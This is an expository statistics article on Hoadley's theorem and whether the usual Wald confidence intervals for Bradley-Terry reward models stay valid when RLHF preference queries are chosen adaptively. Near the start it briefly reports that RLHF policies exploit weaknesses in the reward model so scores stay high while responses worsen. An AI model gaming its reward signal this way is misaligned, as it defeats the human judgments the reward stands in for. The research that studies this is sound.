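# Hoadley's Theorem and Confidence Intervals for Reward Models Fitted from Adaptively Chosen Preference Queries

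## Reward models, preference queries and the usual confidence interval

Bruce Hoadley published Hoadley's theorem in 1971. It concerns maximum likelihood, which estimates an unknown quantity by the value that makes the observed data most probable. The theorem gives conditions under which the error of such an estimate is approximately normal when the observations are independent but follow different distributions. An analyst can then use the usual confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

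People who train AI chat systems want confidence intervals of this kind for reward models, which are statistical models of what human judges prefer. The data are answers of the form "response A is better than response B". Each answer concerns a different pair of responses, so the answers do not share one distribution. Hoadley's theorem allows for this but requires the answers to be independent, and they are not independent when developers use earlier answers to choose the next pair, as they often do. Statisticians disagree about how much of the interval's guarantee still holds in that case.

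### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, with higher scores for responses that people like better. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that already follows instructions fairly well, have it write two responses to each of many prompts, and ask people which response is better. They fit the reward model to people's choices. Then they adjust the language model, now called the "policy", so that its responses score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

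During that last step, the reward model is an imperfect substitute for the human judges. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) describes how responses typically improve along with the score at first, but later get worse while the score stays high, because the policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model. It would therefore help to know where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

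A preference query consists of a prompt and two candidate responses, and a person says which response is better. The standard model of the answers comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952). In the Bradley-Terry model, every response has a reward, and the log-odds that A beats B equal the reward of A minus the reward of B. Most of the theory also assumes that the reward is linear, so a response with feature vector φ has reward θ′φ, where θ is an unknown vector of weights. The features can come from inside the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the size of the feature vector for several models; for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it is 4,096 numbers per response.

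Write x for the feature difference, the features of A minus those of B. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(θ′x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. Developers normally train the whole network, so the features change too. The linear treatment then applies to the last layer only, which is how Shen, Sun and Ton use it in *Reviving The Classics* (2025).

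Let y_i be 1 if the person prefers A on query i and 0 otherwise, and let p_i = σ(θ′x_i). The log-likelihood of n answers is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ],

and the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), θ̂, is the value of θ that makes it largest. At that value the score, the derivative of ℓ with respect to θ, is zero. The score is

S(θ) = Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i,

so each answer contributes its surprise, the gap between the answer and the predicted probability, times the feature difference. Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the Fisher information:

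I(θ) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_i′.

A query adds a lot of information when the two responses have very different features and the outcome is uncertain. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one wins 99 times in 100. Dividing I(θ) by n gives the averaged information. The answers y_i do not appear in the formula, so if the queries are fixed in advance, the information at any given θ is a fixed matrix. If earlier answers influence later queries, the x_i become random, which makes the information random too.

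The interval comes out of a short approximation. Close to the true θ, the error θ̂ − θ is roughly I(θ)^(−1) S(θ). At the true θ the score has mean zero and, for queries fixed in advance and independent answers, variance I(θ). If the score is also close to normal, then θ̂ is close to normal with variance I(θ)^(−1). Nobody knows the true θ, so the analyst puts θ̂ in its place. For the reward gap between two responses with feature difference c, this gives

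c′θ̂ ± 1.96 √( c′ I(θ̂)^(−1) c ).

This is the usual interval, which textbooks call the Wald interval. Shen and colleagues take the normal limit directly from the textbook theory of generalised linear models. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) introduce the reward MLE for a dataset of independent samples.

### An example with 400 answers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer answers with a worked example (A) to answers without one (B). She collects 400 comparisons of A and B, and A wins 220. The model has one feature, x, which equals 1 on every query, so θ is the reward gap between A and B.

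Setting the score to zero gives 220 − 400p = 0, so p̂ = 0.55 and the estimated gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The information is 400 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 99, so the standard error is 1/√99, or 0.10. The usual interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.398, which corresponds to A winning between 50.1% and 59.8% of the time. The interval only just excludes zero. With 219 wins it would have run from about −0.006 to 0.387, and the developer could not have ruled out a tie.

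The 95% refers to the interval's coverage, which is the probability, over repetitions of the whole data collection, that the interval contains the true value. Suppose the true gap is zero and the developer decided beforehand to collect 400 answers. The interval then contains zero whenever A wins between 181 and 219 times, which happens with probability 0.949, so the normal approximation is very good here.

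The usual interval also has close to its nominal coverage in richer models, as long as the samples are independent. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derived intervals for a model in which annotators differ in reliability. They simulated 2,000 datasets at each sample size, and their nominal 95% intervals had average coverage of 95.8% with 200 samples, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600.

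However, coverage is a property of the procedure, and readers can't tell from the interval alone which procedure was used. If the developer had stopped at 400 because the lower end had just risen above zero, she would have the same 220 wins and compute the same interval. But that procedure would stop at a different point each time it was repeated, and its coverage could be far from 95%.

### How queries come to depend on earlier answers

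A query rule is the procedure that picks the next query, and it is adaptive if it uses earlier answers.

In active selection, developers deliberately look for the queries from which they will learn most, because human answers cost money. Shen and colleagues fit a reward model to the answers so far, use it to predict p for each candidate query, and pick the batch whose information matrix has the largest determinant, a criterion called D-optimality in experimental design. They therefore choose the data using the same formula that underlies the standard errors, with p estimated from earlier answers.

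Dropping the factor p(1 − p) and choosing queries by features alone would make the rule non-adaptive on a fixed pool of candidates, but it seems to limit how much the model improves. In the experiments of *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a D-optimal design that did not use the answers did well early on, but its progress then slowed. Those experiments refitted the model after each batch of 50 queries, because waiting for each answer is often impractical. Batching slightly reduces the dependence, since queries cannot be chosen using answers from their own batch.

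Dependence also arises without deliberate design. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. So they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its responses, mixed these with the old comparisons, fitted new reward models, trained new policies, and repeated the process. The queries changed as a result. A late reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out answers on the original kind of comparison and 67% on comparisons from the newest policies, whose responses were harder to tell apart.

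The answers affect the reward model, which affects the policy, which generates the next responses and so affects the next x. Chen and colleagues use the term online RLHF for collecting further comparisons adaptively in this way, and offline RLHF for working from an existing dataset. Online RLHF appears to be normal practice. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through the pipeline only once; developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

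How much this matters for the interval depends on which answers go into the fit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the loop with a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round the previous round's policy wrote both responses. If a developer fits the reward model to the newest round alone, the usual interval is fairly easy to justify, because the policy is already fixed when that round begins and the new answers can be independent of one another given everything earlier. Pooling all rounds puts the early answers into the same likelihood as the later queries they helped to shape. Developers have reason to pool, because in these experiments it gave much better results than the alternatives.

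Another habit is to drop a question once its answer looks settled. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) gives an explicit rule for crowdsourcing tasks in which several workers vote on one question. Voting stops after t votes if the leading answer is ahead by at least C√t − εt, where C and ε are constants that the designer picks. With C = 2 and ε = 0, the required lead after 400 votes is 40, or 220 votes to 180. This is nearly the same as stopping as soon as the usual interval excludes zero.

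In preference learning, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) sends a pair of responses to a human only if the uncertainty about the outcome is high enough. If votes on a pair are collected only until one response has a large enough lead, the number of votes also depends on how people voted.

### What people do with the intervals

Some of the uses are circular, because the interval helps choose the data used to compute the next interval. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, turns upper and lower confidence bounds on the rewards into bounds on the probability that one response beats another, and uses these to guide which responses to compare. An interval of the wrong width does limited harm here, since the developer only wastes some labels on uninformative queries.

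Coverage matters more in pessimistic optimisation, where developers train or select against the low end of the interval to keep the policy away from responses whose high scores may be errors. In their 2025 paper on heterogeneous feedback, Liu and colleagues apply this to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Their version returns the one with the highest lower bound, so a response that scores 1.0 ± 0.8 loses to one that scores 0.7 ± 0.2. If the stated margins are too narrow for the very responses the policy has learned to produce, the method gives less protection against such errors than the intervals suggest.

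The last use is reporting. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses. The site ranks the chatbots by Bradley-Terry scores with confidence intervals, and it samples pairs of chatbots in proportion to how much another vote would shrink the interval. It scores whole chatbots rather than individual responses, and its intervals are a variant of the usual one, with reweighted votes and more robust standard errors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, states that the intervals depend on the model's conditions holding, including unbiased sampling of the comparisons.

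There are other ways to express uncertainty about a reward besides the usual interval. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by a group at ETH Zurich, found that most work relies on ensembles, that is, on training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Another common method, the Laplace approximation, starts from a normal prior on the weights and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. For the linear Bradley-Terry model, the variance of that distribution is found by adding a term for the prior to the same information matrix and inverting the sum, so questions about that matrix apply here too.

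### The open question

The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues presents the normal limit and the Wald intervals much as above, then lists what is different in RLHF. Comparisons may be collected adaptively, prompts may be far from uniform, and annotators may disagree systematically. They call inference that stays valid under all these conditions "largely open".

That verdict is fair for the problems taken together, but they are not equally hard, and adaptive querying can be considered separately. If every annotator answers according to the same Bradley-Terry model with the same θ, the adaptive query rule is the only complication. Even then, Hoadley's theorem as stated cannot settle whether the usual interval still contains the true reward gap in 95% of repetitions, because it requires independent observations. The answer depends largely on whether the averaged information matrix, which is now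 random, approaches a fixed limit as answers accumulate. If the Bradley-Terry model is also wrong, the best-fitting θ can shift with the mix of queries, and it is unclear whether there is one fixed value for the interval to contain.

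## What Hoadley's theorem requires and which query designs meet it

Hoadley (1971), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, used estimation under variable censoring as a motivating example. An engineer might watch several machines, each for a different length of time. If a machine is still running when its observation period ends, the engineer learns only that its lifetime is longer than that period. The observations are independent, but each has its own distribution. Answers to a fixed list of preference queries are similar, since each answer is a coin toss with its own bias p_i.

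The theorem has two parts. The first gives conditions under which the MLE is consistent, meaning that it converges in probability to the true parameter value. The second assumes consistency and gives further conditions under which the MLE is asymptotically normal.

### The conditions

Let θ₀ be the true value and f_i(y|θ) the probability of answer y to query i. The consistency part concerns the log-likelihood ratio

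R_i(θ) = log [ f_i(y_i|θ) / f_i(y_i|θ₀) ],

which is positive when answer i happens to fit θ better than it fits the truth. Maitra and Bhattacharya (2014), in *On Asymptotics Related to Classical Inference in Stochastic Differential Equations*, restate Hoadley's conditions in a form that is easy to check. The set of allowed parameter values is closed. The likelihood f_i is upper semicontinuous in θ, uniformly over i, so values of θ close to a given one never have a much higher likelihood than it does. The largest value of R_i over a small ball, and over all θ with ‖θ‖ > r, is measurable and has a second moment below some constant that is the same for every i. Finally,

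lim (1/n) Σ E[R_i(θ)] < 0 for every θ ≠ θ₀,

and the same holds when the largest value of R_i over ‖θ‖ > r replaces R_i(θ). The expectation of R_i(θ) is never positive, and it is zero when query i cannot distinguish θ from θ₀. So the last condition fails if the developer more or less stops asking queries that tell some wrong value from the right one.

For the normal limit, write s_i(θ) for the derivative of log f_i(y_i|θ), which is what answer i adds to the score, and H_i(θ) for the matrix of second derivatives. Anastasiou (2015), in *Assessing the multivariate normal approximation of the maximum likelihood estimator*, numbers the conditions N1 to N8, for independent observations and an open parameter set:

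- N1. The MLE is consistent: θ̂ → θ₀ in probability.
- N2. The derivatives s_i(θ) and H_i(θ) exist with probability one.
- N3. H_i(θ) is a continuous function of θ and a measurable function of the answer.
- N4. Each answer's contribution to the score has mean zero: E_θ[s_i(θ)] = 0.
- N5. The variance of that contribution equals the expected curvature of the log-likelihood: E_θ[s_i(θ)s_i(θ)′] = −E_θ[H_i(θ)] = I_i(θ), the Fisher information of query i.
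- N6. The averaged information converges: (1/n) Σ I_i(θ) → Ī(θ), where Ī(θ) is a positive definite matrix.
- N7. No handful of answers dominates the score: for some δ > 0 and every fixed vector λ, Σ E|λ′s_i(θ₀)|^(2+δ) / n^(1+δ/2) → 0. This is Lyapunov's condition.
- N8. Near the truth the second derivatives have a common kind of bound: for some ε > 0, every entry of H_i(θ) is at most B_i in absolute value whenever ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε, and E[B_i^(1+δ)] ≤ K for some δ > 0 and a K that does not depend on i.

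The conclusion is that √n(θ̂ − θ₀) converges in distribution to N(0, Ī(θ₀)^(−1)).

The restatements do not quite agree. Maitra and Bhattacharya require H_i to be continuous "uniformly in i", and keep that wording in *On Classical and Bayesian Asymptotics in Stochastic Differential Equations with Random Effects* (2016), whereas Anastasiou's N3 requires only continuity. Maitra and Bhattacharya also replace N7 with a bound on the third absolute moments of the score terms. This stronger condition implies N7 with δ = 1, because a sum of n bounded terms divided by n^(3/2) goes to zero. The difference over uniformity is more serious, because the usual proof relies on uniformity in i.

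### The proof

At the MLE the score is zero. Expanding the score around θ₀ gives

0 = S(θ₀) − n A_n (θ̂ − θ₀),

where A_n is the average of −H_i over all n answers and over the straight line from θ₀ to θ̂. Rearranging,

√n(θ̂ − θ₀) = A_n^(−1) · S(θ₀)/√n.

So the proof has to show that S(θ₀)/√n becomes normal and that A_n approaches a fixed invertible matrix.

The score is a sum of independent terms with mean zero (N4), so its variance is the sum of their variances. The variance of S(θ₀)/√n equals the averaged information at θ₀ (N5), which tends to Ī(θ₀) (N6). Lyapunov's central limit theorem covers sums of independent terms that are not identically distributed. It applies here because of N7, so S(θ₀)/√n converges to N(0, Ī(θ₀)).

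The argument for A_n starts with the average of −H_i at the true value. Its expectation is again the averaged information, so a law of large numbers should take it to Ī(θ₀). With identically distributed data, a finite mean would be enough. Here the distributions vary, and rare, enormous values that a sample would usually miss could account for more and more of the mean in later observations. N8 excludes this with a common bound on a moment slightly above the first. The bound makes the variables uniformly integrable, meaning that very large values contribute little to the expectation for all i at once. Hoadley names uniform integrability as the key concept of the paper. In *Asymptotic properties of maximum likelihood estimators based on progressive Type-II censoring*, Lin and Balakrishnan (2011) built their own proof on the resulting law of large numbers.

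But A_n involves H_i at points between θ₀ and θ̂, and θ̂ is random and depends on the same answers, so convergence at each fixed θ isn't enough. Let w_i(ε) be the largest difference between H_i(θ) and H_i(θ₀) for θ within ε of θ₀. When θ̂ is within ε of θ₀, which N1 guarantees with high probability for large n, replacing A_n by its value at θ₀ changes it by at most the average of the w_i(ε). If the H_i are continuous uniformly in i, the w_i(ε) go to zero uniformly in i as ε goes to zero. They are also at most 2B_i, so by uniform integrability their expectations go to zero uniformly too, and the average is small with high probability when ε is small.

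This step has a gap if each H_i is only assumed to be continuous. Later H_i could change more and more sharply, so that the average of the w_i(ε) stayed above some fixed positive level however small ε was. N8 doesn't rule this out, because it limits the size of the second derivatives but not how fast they change. It is therefore safer to read N3 as including the word "uniformly".

Slutsky's theorem allows a factor that converges to a constant to be replaced by that constant. The limit is therefore Ī(θ₀)^(−1) times a N(0, Ī(θ₀)) variable, which has variance Ī(θ₀)^(−1). The usual interval computes its standard errors from the information at θ̂ instead of θ₀. The same uniformity argument justifies this substitution when the information is a smooth function of θ, as it is for preference queries, so coverage tends to 95%.

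The proof uses independence to add the variances and to apply the central limit theorem and the law of large numbers. These tools have martingale versions for terms that have mean zero given the past, and the argument for keeping the interval under adaptive queries relies on them.

Philippou and Roussas (1973), in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Likelihood Function in the Independent not Identically Distributed Case*, give a second classical way to derive the limit, using the likelihood ratio between θ and a nearby value θ + h/√n. Instead of second derivatives, they need only a mean-square derivative of the square root of the ratio. They still assume that the averaged information converges to a positive definite limit. They also show that if the true parameter is θ + h/√n, the score computed at θ, divided by √n, keeps its limiting variance while its mean shifts by Ī(θ)h. Multiplying by Ī(θ)^(−1)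 shows that the estimate shifts by h/√n, the same amount as the true parameter. Coverage is therefore correct at each fixed parameter value and also at values that approach it at the rate of a standard error, which is slightly stronger than pointwise validity. Roussas and Philippou (1975), in *Asymptotic normality of the maximum likelihood estimate*, treat the MLE itself in the same setting.

### Checking the conditions for preference queries

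Suppose the developer writes down the list of queries before seeing any answers, people answer independently according to the Bradley-Terry model, and no feature difference is longer than M. Then

s_i(θ) = (y_i − p_i)x_i and H_i(θ) = −p_i(1 − p_i)x_i x_i′.

N2 holds because s_i and H_i exist for every θ. N4 holds because y_i has mean p_i, and N5 because y_i has variance p_i(1 − p_i). The slope of the logistic function, σ(1 − σ), changes at a rate of at most 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. So H_i changes by at most 0.096M³ per unit of θ for every query, and N3 holds with or without "uniformly". No entry of s_i exceeds M, so the sum in N7 is at most a constant times n, and the sum divided by n^(1+δ/2) goes to zero as n grows. No entry of H_i exceeds M²/4 at any θ, so N8 holds with B_i = M²/4.

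Consistency (N1) takes slightly more work. Assume that θ₀ lies strictly inside a large closed ball of radius R and restrict θ to that ball. This satisfies the closed set in the consistency part, and since θ̂ ends up near θ₀ it also gives the normality proof the interior point it needs. R_i is bounded and changes smoothly at a rate that is the same for all i, and choosing r above R leaves no distant values of θ to worry about. For the remaining condition, let c be the smallest slope of the logistic function between −MR and MR. Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on how distinguishable two distributions are, gives

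−(1/n) Σ E[R_i(θ)] ≥ 2c² (θ − θ₀)′ [ (1/n) Σ x_i x_i′ ] (θ − θ₀).

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the matrix in square brackets is at least four times the averaged information. If N6 holds, that matrix is bounded away from zero in every direction, and the estimate is consistent.

Without the ball, the MLE may not exist. If A wins all 400 of its comparisons with B, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap goes to infinity. Gourieroux and Monfort analyse the MLE's existence and strong consistency for models of this kind in *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimator in dichotomous logit models* (1981).

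Hjort and Pollard (2011), in *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes*, give a shorter proof for logistic regression that needs no separate consistency step. The logistic log-likelihood is concave, and concave random functions that converge at each point automatically converge uniformly on bounded closed sets. This, they write, buys "both consistency and asymptotic normality with the same dollar". They look at the log-likelihood at θ₀ + s/√n, relative to its value at θ₀. It equals

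s′U_n − ½ s′(J_n/n)s − r_n(s),

where U_n is S(θ₀)/√n, J_n is the total information at θ₀ and r_n is a remainder. The first two terms form a parabola with its peak at (J_n/n)^(−1)U_n. The remainder, relative to the quadratic term, is at most (1/3)a·e^a, where a is the distance from θ₀ times the length of the longest feature difference. With M = 1 and a standard error of 0.1, two standard errors away from the truth give a = 0.2, and the remainder is at most 8% of the quadratic term. The result requires the information to converge only at θ₀, and it allows feature differences to grow as long as the longest is small compared with √n.

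For bounded features, then, N6 is the only condition that depends on how the developer chose the queries, apart from independence itself.

The theorem also assumes that the number of features d stays fixed as n grows. Under slightly different conditions, Anastasiou gives an explicit bound on the error of the normal approximation. The bound shrinks like 1/√n for fixed d, but if d grows, it is guaranteed to approach zero only when d grows more slowly than n^(1/12). With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, n would have to be well above 4,096¹², or about 2 × 10⁴³. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but the asymptotic theorem still offers little direct assurance about a reward model with thousands of free weights.

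### When the averaged information does not settle

Suppose the developer from the earlier example now studies two features. A type 1 query compares a response that has a worked example with one that lacks it, so x = (1, 0)′. A type 2 query does the same for a closing summary, so x = (0, 1)′. The reward gaps are θ₁ and θ₂, and both are truly zero. Every answer is a fair coin toss and adds 1/4 to the information about one of the gaps. If she asks the two types in equal shares, the averaged information is

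diag(1/8, 1/8)

at every even n. After 800 queries the total is 100 for each gap and the standard errors are 0.1. N6 holds and Hoadley's theorem applies.

Suppose she asks the queries in blocks that double in length: 100 of type 1, then 200 of type 2, then 400 of type 1, and so on. She still fixes everything in advance, but each new block is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the share of type 1 queries keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

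| Queries asked | Type 1 answers | Averaged information for θ₁ | Standard error for θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| 3,100 | 2,100 | 0.169 | 0.044 |
| 6,300 | 2,100 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| 12,700 | 8,500 | 0.167 | 0.022 |

The averaged information has no limit, so N6 fails. The conclusion of Hoadley's theorem also fails, because the standard deviation of √n(θ̂₁ − θ₁) oscillates between about 3.5 and 2.4. The interval for θ₁ is still valid because it depends only on the type 1 answers, which are independent and identically distributed, and their number was fixed beforehand and goes to infinity.

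Only the scaling by √n causes the problem. A second theorem by Hjort and Pollard scales the error by the actual information instead and concludes that J_n^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ₀) tends to a standard normal distribution. This holds if the largest value of ‖J_n^(−1/2)x_i‖ among the first n queries goes to zero, so that no single query carries a noticeable part of the information. Nothing else has to converge, because the variance of the scaled score is exactly the identity matrix at every n. In the block design, the largest value is about 0.089 after 1,500 queries and goes to zero as n grows.

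Hoadley's proof also leads to this conclusion. The averaged information stays within a bounded set of positive definite matrices, so every sequence of sample sizes has a subsequence along which it converges, and the proof works along each such subsequence. The limit of √n(θ̂ − θ₀) can differ between these subsequences, but the limit of θ̂ − θ₀ divided by its standard error is always N(0, 1), so the whole sequence of these ratios also converges to N(0, 1).

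The subsequences here must be of sample sizes, not of observations. In their application to random processes observed for different lengths of time, Maitra and Bhattacharya satisfy N6 by keeping a subsequence of observations whose settings converge. In the block design, that could mean keeping only type 1 queries, which would leave no information about θ₂. Bounded features alone do not guarantee N6 for the data actually collected.

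N6 also fails when the averaged information converges to a limit that is not invertible. Suppose the developer asks type 2 queries more and more rarely, about n^(3/4) times in n queries. After 10,000 queries she has about 1,000 type 2 answers and a usable standard error of 0.063 for θ₂. But the share of type 2 queries tends to zero, and so does the averaged information about θ₂.

Fahrmeir and Kaufmann (1985), in *Consistency and Asymptotic Normality of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, cover this case. They study generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and for bounded features they give conditions that do not involve the unknown θ. Shao (1992), in *Jackknifing in Generalized Linear Models*, obtains their normal limit from a condition on the matrix D_n = Σ x_i x_i′, which a developer can compute from the query list. Its smallest eigenvalue has to go to infinity,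 and

[λ_max(D_n)]^((1+δ)/2) / λ_min(D_n)

has to stay bounded for some δ between 0 and 1. In words, the least-studied direction must gain information somewhat faster than the square root of the best-studied one. With n^(3/4) type 2 queries this holds for δ = 1/2. The limit is stated for c′θ̂ divided by its standard error, with the information evaluated at θ̂, which is precisely what the usual interval for a reward gap uses.

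When there are only about log n type 2 queries, Shao's condition fails but Hjort and Pollard's still holds. This difference is of little practical use, because log n is about 9 when n is 10,000, and nine answers are too few for a normal approximation.

For queries fixed in advance, N6 is sufficient but stronger than necessary. However, these extensions all depend on J_n being nonrandom. Under an adaptive query rule, J_n can be correlated with the score, and dividing by it may distort the distribution. Hoadley's N6 concerns a fixed sequence of matrices, so it does not cover this case.

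### Designs that the theorem covers

The clearest case is a fixed list, in which the developer chooses the queries and their number before seeing any answers, and the mix of queries stabilizes as the list grows. The list may be random. If she draws queries independently from a fixed pool, without regard to the answers, she can treat the draws as given. Hjort and Pollard note that N6 then follows if the feature differences have finite second moments and the limit is invertible. Even with a fixed list, the answers may not be independent. Shao points out that when several people collect data, the data from each person are often positively correlated. He shows that the jackknife, which refits the model with parts of the data left out, can still give valid standard errors if one leaves out a whole cluster at a time. For preference data, the natural cluster is one annotator's answers.

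Optimal designs computed from features alone are fixed lists too. *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models* (2019) uses the fact that the parameter affects each observation's information matrix only through a positive scalar factor. For a preference query, this matrix is p(1 − p)xx′, and the factor is p(1 − p). A developer can set the factor to 1/4 throughout, as if all rewards were equal, and choose the D-optimal list on that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the interval's width changes but its coverage does not. If every true win probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, the factor is at least 0.09, so the standard errors are at most 1.67 times what she planned for.

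N6 can fail here because several mixes of queries can be equally good by this criterion. For example, if feature differences can point anywhere on a circle, any equal mix of two perpendicular directions is optimal. If a procedure switches back and forth among the tied mixes, staying with each for longer and longer periods, the average of xx′ converges, but the average of p(1 − p)xx′ at the true θ need not. The conditions of Fahrmeir and Kaufmann still hold, and the interval is valid.

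The third design lets the developer use earlier answers to choose later queries while staying within Hoadley's setting. She runs a pilot, uses it to estimate θ, computes the best design for that estimate, and freezes it. Then she collects new answers and fits the reward model to these alone. Given the pilot, the later queries are a fixed list and the later answers are independent. If the frozen design satisfies N6, coverage given the pilot tends to 95%. This holds for each possible pilot result. Overall coverage is the average over those results, so it also tends to 95%. Fitting the reward model only to answers from the newest round of iterated RLHF is an example of this design, with the earlier rounds as the pilot.

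The drawback is that the pilot answers don't count toward the final estimate. If 200 of 1,000 answers go to the pilot, the standard errors are about 12% larger than if all 1,000 had counted, so the improved design has to yield 25% more information per query to make up for the loss. Also, if one response wins nearly every pilot comparison, the estimated p(1 − p) is close to zero and the optimal design may leave out that kind of query, in which case N6 fails. Reserving a fixed share of the later queries for a broad spread of comparisons prevents this.

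The developer has to fix everything about the second stage in advance, including when it ends, so she can't stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. She also can't add the pilot answers back into the fit to recover the lost precision, because Hoadley's theorem does not apply to the pooled answers.

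## The case that the usual interval survives adaptive queries

Statisticians who study sequential experiments have long argued that a developer can often compute the usual interval from all her data, pilot answers included, as if she had fixed every query in advance. Ford and Silvey (1980), in *A Sequentially Constructed Design for Estimating a Non-Linear Parametric Function*, simulated a simple problem of this kind and concluded that an analyst can in effect ignore the sequential design. Wu (1985), in *Asymptotic Inference from Sequential Design in a Nonlinear Situation*, justified this theoretically by showing that ordinary confidence regions are asymptotically valid for sequential designs in general linear models, including for nonlinear parameters.

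The theory behind this view is nearly as old as Hoadley's theorem. Heijmans and Magnus (1977) wrote in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators in a Nonlinear Regression Model* that almost all results still concerned independent, identically distributed data, and named a paper by Crowder as one of two recent exceptions. In *Asymptotic normality of maximum likelihood estimators from multiparameter response-driven designs*, Rosenberger, Flournoy and Durham (1997) gave conditions for adaptive designs with several parameters. They said these conditions might not be the most general but were easy to verify for their three designs.

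### The query rule drops out of the likelihood

Suppose the developer runs an adaptive query rule for n queries, with n fixed in advance. The probability of the whole record of queries and answers is

Π q_i(x_i | past) · p_i^(y_i) (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i),

where q_i is the probability that the rule picks x_i, given all earlier queries and answers. The rule may use an estimate of θ, but that estimate is a function of the recorded answers. Once the record is given, q_i is a number that does not depend on the unknown θ. Taking logarithms turns the q_i into a constant added to the log-likelihood of a fixed list. The same θ̂ maximises both, and all the derivatives agree.

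This requires that an annotator's answer depend on the past only through the query in front of her. It also requires that the developer discard a query only for a reason known before its answer came in. If the developer discards it because of its answer or later ones, the remaining answers no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model.

So the developer needs no new software. But the rule would pick different queries each time the data were collected, so θ̂ can have a different distribution than it would with a fixed list.

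### A martingale instead of independent terms

Once the past and the current query are given, y_i still has mean p_i. Each term of the score therefore satisfies

E[ (y_i − p_i) x_i | past, x_i ] = 0,

which makes it a martingale difference, a random term whose mean is zero given everything that happened before it. Such terms can depend on one another. Take the developer with two features whose reward gaps are both zero, and suppose she starts with a type 1 query. If A wins she asks type 1 again, and otherwise she asks type 2. The first answer now decides which feature the second score term concerns. Its sign, however, comes from a fresh coin toss, so the two terms are uncorrelated.

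The same holds for any i < j. Since s_j has mean zero given the past, and s_i is part of that past,

E[s_i s_j′] = E[ s_i E(s_j′ | past) ] = 0.

The variance of the score is thus still the sum of the variances of its terms, as in Hoadley's proof. In place of the central limit theorem for independent terms, the argument uses the martingale central limit theorem. Fix a vector λ and let ξ_i = λ′s_i/√n. The theorem has two conditions:

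- Σ E[ξ_i² | past, x_i] tends in probability to a constant v.
- For every ε > 0, the part of this sum that comes from values of |ξ_i| above ε tends to zero.

Then Σ ξ_i converges in distribution to N(0, v). With feature differences of norm at most M, |ξ_i| is at most ‖λ‖M/√n, so for large n no |ξ_i| exceeds ε and the second condition holds. The sum in the first condition is λ′Ī_n(θ₀)λ, where Ī_n is the averaged information of the queries asked. So the theorem applies if the averaged information at the true parameter tends to a fixed matrix.

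This is the usual form of the stability condition. In general, the accumulated information, divided by some nonrandom sequence, has to tend in probability to a fixed invertible limit. The limit should be fixed because the score behaves like a random walk whose running time is the accumulated information. If that time is nearly the same after n queries in every repetition, the walk's position is close to normal, but if it depends on where the walk has been, the position need not be normal.

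### Hoadley's conditions one by one

The table goes through the conditions for a Bradley-Terry model with bounded features.

| Hoadley's condition | With an adaptive query rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | Lost | Earlier answers influence later queries |
| N1: the MLE is consistent | Not automatic | A rule can neglect some feature |
| N2 and N3: the derivatives exist and are continuous | Hold | For a given x_i the formulas are the same |
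| N4: score terms have mean zero | Holds given the past | y_i has mean p_i once x_i is given |
| N5: variance of a score term equals expected curvature | Holds given the past | y_i has variance p_i(1 − p_i) once x_i is given |
| N6: the averaged information converges | Not automatic | The averaged information is now random |
| N7: no handful of answers dominates | Holds | No score term is longer than M |
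| N8: second derivatives have a common bound | Holds | No entry of H_i exceeds M²/4 |

As Anastasiou states it, N6 requires convergence at every θ, but the usual interval needs it only at θ₀, as long as the information at nearby values of θ is close to that at θ₀.

For preference queries the closeness comes free. The factor p(1 − p) changes by at most 1/(6√3), or about 0.0962, per unit of log-odds. Moving from θ₀ to θ changes the log-odds of any query by at most M‖θ − θ₀‖, and the matrix x_i x_i′ has norm at most M². Hence

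‖Ī_n(θ) − Ī_n(θ₀)‖ ≤ 0.0962 M³ ‖θ − θ₀‖.

This holds whatever rule picked the queries.

A relative bound is more useful than an absolute one for a feature that the developer has rarely asked about, because the information about that feature is small. The logarithm of p(1 − p) changes by at most 1 per unit of log-odds. In every direction, the information at θ̂ is therefore within a factor e^a of the information at θ₀, where a = M‖θ̂ − θ₀‖. If M = 1 and the estimate is off by 0.1, the information is off by at most 10.5% and the standard error by about 5%.

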